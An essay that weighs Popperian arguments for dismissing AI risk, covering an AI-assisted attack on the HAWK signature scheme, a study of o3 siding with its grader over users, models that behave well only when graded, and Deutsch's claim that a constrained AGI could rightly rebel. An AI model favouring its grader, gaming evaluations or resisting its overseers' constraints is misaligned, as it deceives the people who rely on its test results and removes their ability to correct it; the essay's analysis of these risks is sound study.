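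The results of 2026 don't meet this standard. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and he brought it to Claude. The August result comes slightly closer, since Anthropic calls it an unintended by-product of a request to settle the hypothesis, and Claude volunteered to write it up. But Claude came across that result while working on a problem it had been given. The rest of Altman's test would be hard to apply to any model, because a system trained on human writing can give a persuasive account of its motives whether or not it is true.

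*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* argues that nothing could count against the idea of a universal explainer, because Deutsch could call anything an AI produced mimicry. This overstates the case, since Deutsch did say what would convince him. Hall, the podcaster who raised the white-swan argument, replied that science needs falsifiable theories but that it is "a grave error" to demand them in philosophy. Popper would have agreed with that much, since he thought that people can't refute a philosophical theory by observation but can still criticise it, for instance by asking whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve.

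That defence may cover the claim that people are universal explainers, but it doesn't cover the claim that research on trained networks brings AGI no closer, which is a prediction about what engineers will get from that research. The prediction is false if the first program that Hackethal accepts as an AGI has a trained network at its core, or if its builders learned how to write it by studying one. Unfortunately, this can't be tested until such a program exists.

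An earlier test would be whether a trained system could notice a conflict between a scientific theory and the evidence without anyone pointing it out, explain the conflict with a concept that people had not supplied, and produce an explanation that survived experiments designed by its critics. A defender who would accept this as a refutation has a testable thesis. One who would still call it mimicry needs to name an observable difference between mimicking such a discovery and making it. In 2020, proving a famous open conjecture would have been a natural example of something no trained network could do.

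## Does the argument justify dismissing the risks of current AI?

Trained networks could do a great deal of harm even if they never become creative, so anyone who wants to dismiss the risks of AI on Popperian grounds needs a further argument. The usual one is that a system that isn't creative is a tool, and the danger comes from whoever uses it. A creative system, on this view, is a person, and fearing or restraining a person in advance because of what they are made of is prejudice.

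Hackethal's titles and episode descriptions suggest this view but don't give the reasons for it. The second episode of *Artificial Creativity* concerns "alleged dangers", and its references include Pessimists Archive, a Twitter account that collects examples of past panics about new technology. The description of Lövgren's *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist* lists AI risk among the topics but gives no argument for the title. In March 2020 Hackethal released "Value Alignment", a 22-minute episode Hackethal calls impromptu, on how to ensure that an AGI does "the right thing" (Hackethal's quotation marks). The title of the book's chapter on ethics and dangers doesn't make clear whether the dangers are to people or to the AGI.

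Deutsch (2019) gives the fuller argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He says that "oppressing" Apple's assistant Siri with humiliating tasks may be weird but does Siri no harm. His example of existing AI is the chess engine. He writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's search more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI, by contrast, could choose to lose or invent a different game. Deutsch thinks that anything able to create explanations must do so in fundamentally the same way, so he calls all such beings people, whatever they are made of.

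### Danger without creativity

Deutsch says little in his essay about how much damage an uncreative system could do. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a critic who signs as Eli paraphrases the critical rationalists as holding that powerful but uncreative systems pose some risk, but not extreme risk, because they "won't be strategic, creative adversaries". Eli reports that the critical rationalists who had responded so far accepted this summary.

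Their own view of animals makes this hard to accept as a general rule. If only people are creative, then a tiger is uncreative, yet it is dangerous without anyone using it. Smallpox had no mind and killed hundreds of millions of people. A defender can rightly answer that people eventually beat smallpox because they were creative and the virus wasn't. That is a good reason for optimism over the long run, but beating smallpox took centuries.

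An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is a good test case for AI. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message, such as a software update, comes from its supposed sender. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Experts had been reviewing it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much stronger attack than those already known. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

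HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they had confirmed the central result, that the attack roughly halves the "block size" an attacker needs to recover an equivalent secret key. The attacker tackles the problem in pieces of this size, and the work grows exponentially with it. In a simple estimate, block size β takes 2^(cβ) steps for some constant c, so halving β reduces the number of steps to its square root. A key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to recover would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

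Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack affects no system in use. But a forged signature harms its victim whether or not the machine that found the flaw was creative in Popper's sense. Only the machine's competence at one task mattered here. The critical rationalists' reassurance also relied on uncreative systems being unable to come up with something their opponents hadn't thought of. Mythos Preview found what two years of expert review had missed. Either an uncreative system did this, or Mythos Preview is creative and the first half of the dilemma doesn't apply to it.

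A defender can point out that a person was in charge. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher's prompts from the project, which also attacked a weakened version of the AES cipher. The researcher complains that the models don't try because they think the problem is impossible, refuses to change targets, and keeps demanding something worth publishing. This looks much more like a person pushing a tool to keep working than a machine pursuing plans of its own. In this case the user also meant well, and the flaw became known before anyone depended on the scheme.

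All of that supports the claim that the danger comes from users, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Deutsch himself says the existential dangers of growing knowledge lie in "weapons in the hands of the enemies of civilization". If a tool lets one person with $100,000 do what previously required a team of specialists, there are more people to worry about, and Popperians have no special reason to worry less than anyone else.

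### Whom does an obedient system obey?

The word "tool" also implies that the system does what its user wants. Deutsch borrows an old textbook joke that a computer is a TOM, a Totally Obedient Moron, and contrasts this with the disobedient program he hopes someone will write. But a model trained by reinforcement learning has at least two parties it might obey, the user and the grader.

In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs" (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

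In this run, the model deferred more to the grader as it received more reinforcement learning. But the setup was artificial. The researchers introduced the conflicting beliefs themselves, and the run had no safety training, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a released model would side with a grader against its user.

The equation for replicating ideas illustrates how such a trend might arise. Suppose a model starts with two equally strong habits, doing what the grader rewards and doing what the user wants, which agree on 90% of tasks. The first habit scores 1 every time, while the second averages 0.9. If each round of training changes the habits' shares in proportion to their scores, the ratio of the first share to the second grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, per round. After 20 rounds it is about 8 to 1. Real training is messier, but the calculation doesn't assume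 that the model can invent ideas or feel resentment.

A defender can therefore accept the finding and keep Hackethal's claims about creativity. On this view, the model is a faulty tool, like a thermostat mounted too close to a radiator. Engineers should fix it, and saying that it "wants" reward adds nothing. This reply is reasonable, and it usefully corrects anyone who infers a scheming mind from a misbehaving program.

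It is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, however. Engineers take faults in tools seriously because tools have no judgement to correct them. This fault is also hard to fix. The natural remedy is to score the model's behaviour and retrain it, but this rewards whatever raises the new score. If the model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being graded, its test results will be better than its behaviour elsewhere. Engineers may well solve this problem, but much of the work required is what people call AI safety research.

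Eli raises a slower danger that also requires no creativity from AI. People may hand over more and more of civilisation's key functions to powerful systems that aren't general intelligences, and so lose control of civilisation as a whole. A defender of the argument could fairly blame the people who handed over those functions, but control would still have been lost.

Popperians disagree about whether current AI is just an obedient tool. In one episode of their podcast, *The Theory of Anything*, Nielson, Johansen and their guest Dan Gish ask whether it makes sense to deny that OpenAI's or DeepMind's work is at least an important stepping stone to human-level creativity. They also question what critical rationalists mean when they call these systems the opposite of human intelligence because they are obedient. Another episode, "The Rational Doomers", is closer in tone to Hackethal's view. Its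 description calls the expectation of an AI apocalypse a "pessimistic assertion" and asks why it has become popular among people who consider themselves especially rational and what assumptions it rests on. Only the question about assumptions matters for judging the risk, because a belief's popularity doesn't show whether it is true.

### Persons can be dangerous too

On the other side of the dilemma, Deutsch grants more risk than the word "racist" suggests. He writes that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and he expects some of them to be criminals. But he claims that an AGI raised among decent people, without constraints on its thinking, has no inherent tendency to violence. He therefore thinks the way to avoid a robot apocalypse is to give AGIs full rights and membership in the culture. Courts could fine AGIs that break the law, and an AGI couldn't escape punishment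 simply by copying itself, because it would have to share its hardware with the copy.

Deutsch thinks that constraining an AGI's thoughts would be both wrong and reckless. In a passage of his *Aeon* essay that Gizmodo quotes, he says that treating AGIs like other programs would be "brainwashing, slavery and tyranny", and that creative beings cannot be enslaved forever. In the 2019 essay, he says that an AGI built so that it cannot help playing chess would be morally entitled to rebel.

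If AGIs are as dangerous as humans, people may at least take the precautions against them that they take against each other. A bank that requires two employees to open the vault isn't prejudiced against either of them. It is prejudiced to assume that every AGI will be a murderer because it runs on silicon, but not to ask, before building one, what it will care about and what it will be able to do.

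Popperians hold that an AGI's goals are ideas like any others, so it can criticise them, and people can reason with it about them. As Eli reports the position, creative beings tend to improve their goals over time, and trying to fix an AGI's values in place would either break its creativity or produce a "slave-monstrosity".

Eli agrees that an AGI could revise its goals and that locking in anyone's present values would be abhorrent, but disagrees about where the revision leads. A student deciding whether to become a doctor weighs money, happiness and the number of lives they might save, all of which they already care about. If someone told them to paint things orange instead, because the world would then contain more orange things, the argument would be valid but the student would ignore it. Eli concludes that an argument can persuade an agent only if it appeals to something the agent already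 values. Humans can usually find common ground because evolution gave most of them empathy, a sense of fairness and a wish to be liked. An AGI would start with whatever values its design and training gave it.

Eli's extreme case is an AGI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. It can consider other goals, but it judges each by whether adopting it would produce more paperclips, so it has no reason to switch. A Popperian can object that this assumes what is in dispute. People sometimes guess a new aim and come to care about it without deriving it from an old one, and Deutsch says that an AGI's objectives must be part of what it creates as it thinks. If that is right, a mind that could never drop its one aim wouldn't be an AGI in his sense. But to show that AGI would be safe, he needs the stronger claim that a mind free to change its aims will change them for the better, and soon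 enough.

Deutsch's account of prehistory is evidence against the claim that an AGI would correct its errors "soon enough". He holds that early humans were fully capable of creative thought, yet lived for hundreds of thousands of years in cultures that suppressed new ideas with great cruelty. Their ability to correct errors did not prevent this. He replies that "the Enlightenment has happened since then", so an AGI would grow up in a better culture. That reply makes an AGI's safety depend on its upbringing rather than on its being a person. The position Eli paraphrases has the same problem, because it allows that a powerful AGI might get stuck on a bad idea and do a lot of damage before abandoning it.

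How much damage an AGI could do depends on its power. Deutsch argues that human brains are universal, so they can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this proves much less than it seems to. In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post with a discussion underneath, Häggström (2022) says that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. His anonymous opponent objected that Deutsch never claimed humanity couldn't be wiped out, and the 2019 essay supports this objection. The chess example is still a good answer to anyone who infers safety from universality.

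The same discussion quotes Elliot Temple, another critical rationalist, who says that an AGI with a thousand times a human brain's computing power would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. Temple offers this as reassurance, but a thousand people who never disagree about their purpose could do a great deal, and Deutsch's equalising technology would have to reach everyone else first. Eli assumes without argument that hostile AGIs would succeed in destroying humanity, and the essay's conclusion that extinction is the default outcome depends on that assumption.

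### Raising an AGI

Someone can accept the moral objection to constraining AI and still fear it, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that nobody should build a person to be either. His example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the child she belongs to. Klara is happy, but Schwitzgebel thinks her makers did something terrible by leaving her unable to value herself as an equal.

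Yet he also says that a superintelligent AI with bad or misaligned goals might cause human extinction. Together the two claims make the problem harder, because they imply that making an artificial person safe by design would be wrong and not doing so would be dangerous. If both are true, the obvious course is to hold off building one, which wrongs nobody because there isn't yet an artificial person to be prejudiced against.

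Häggström doubts the moral objection itself. If giving an AGI values amounts to slavery, he says, then so does bringing up children to share their parents' values. Deutsch can answer that good parents leave a child free to reject what they teach, which is the freedom he wants for AGIs. But good parents also restrict small children, for example by keeping them away from kitchen knives. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose a similar kind of parenting, in which humans gradually reduce their control over a developing AGI. Since Deutsch says that creating an AGI is much more like raising a child than like programming, he would have trouble calling every early limit tyranny.

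A developer would also have to know whether they had built a tool or a person. Training a tool to obey is right, but Deutsch considers it monstrous to train a person that way. Giving a faulty tool a person's freedom could be a disaster. Deutsch thinks people will know an AGI when they see one, though he calls this ability only partial. Schwitzgebel expects that even a century may be too short to settle what makes something a person and how to tell whether an AI is one.
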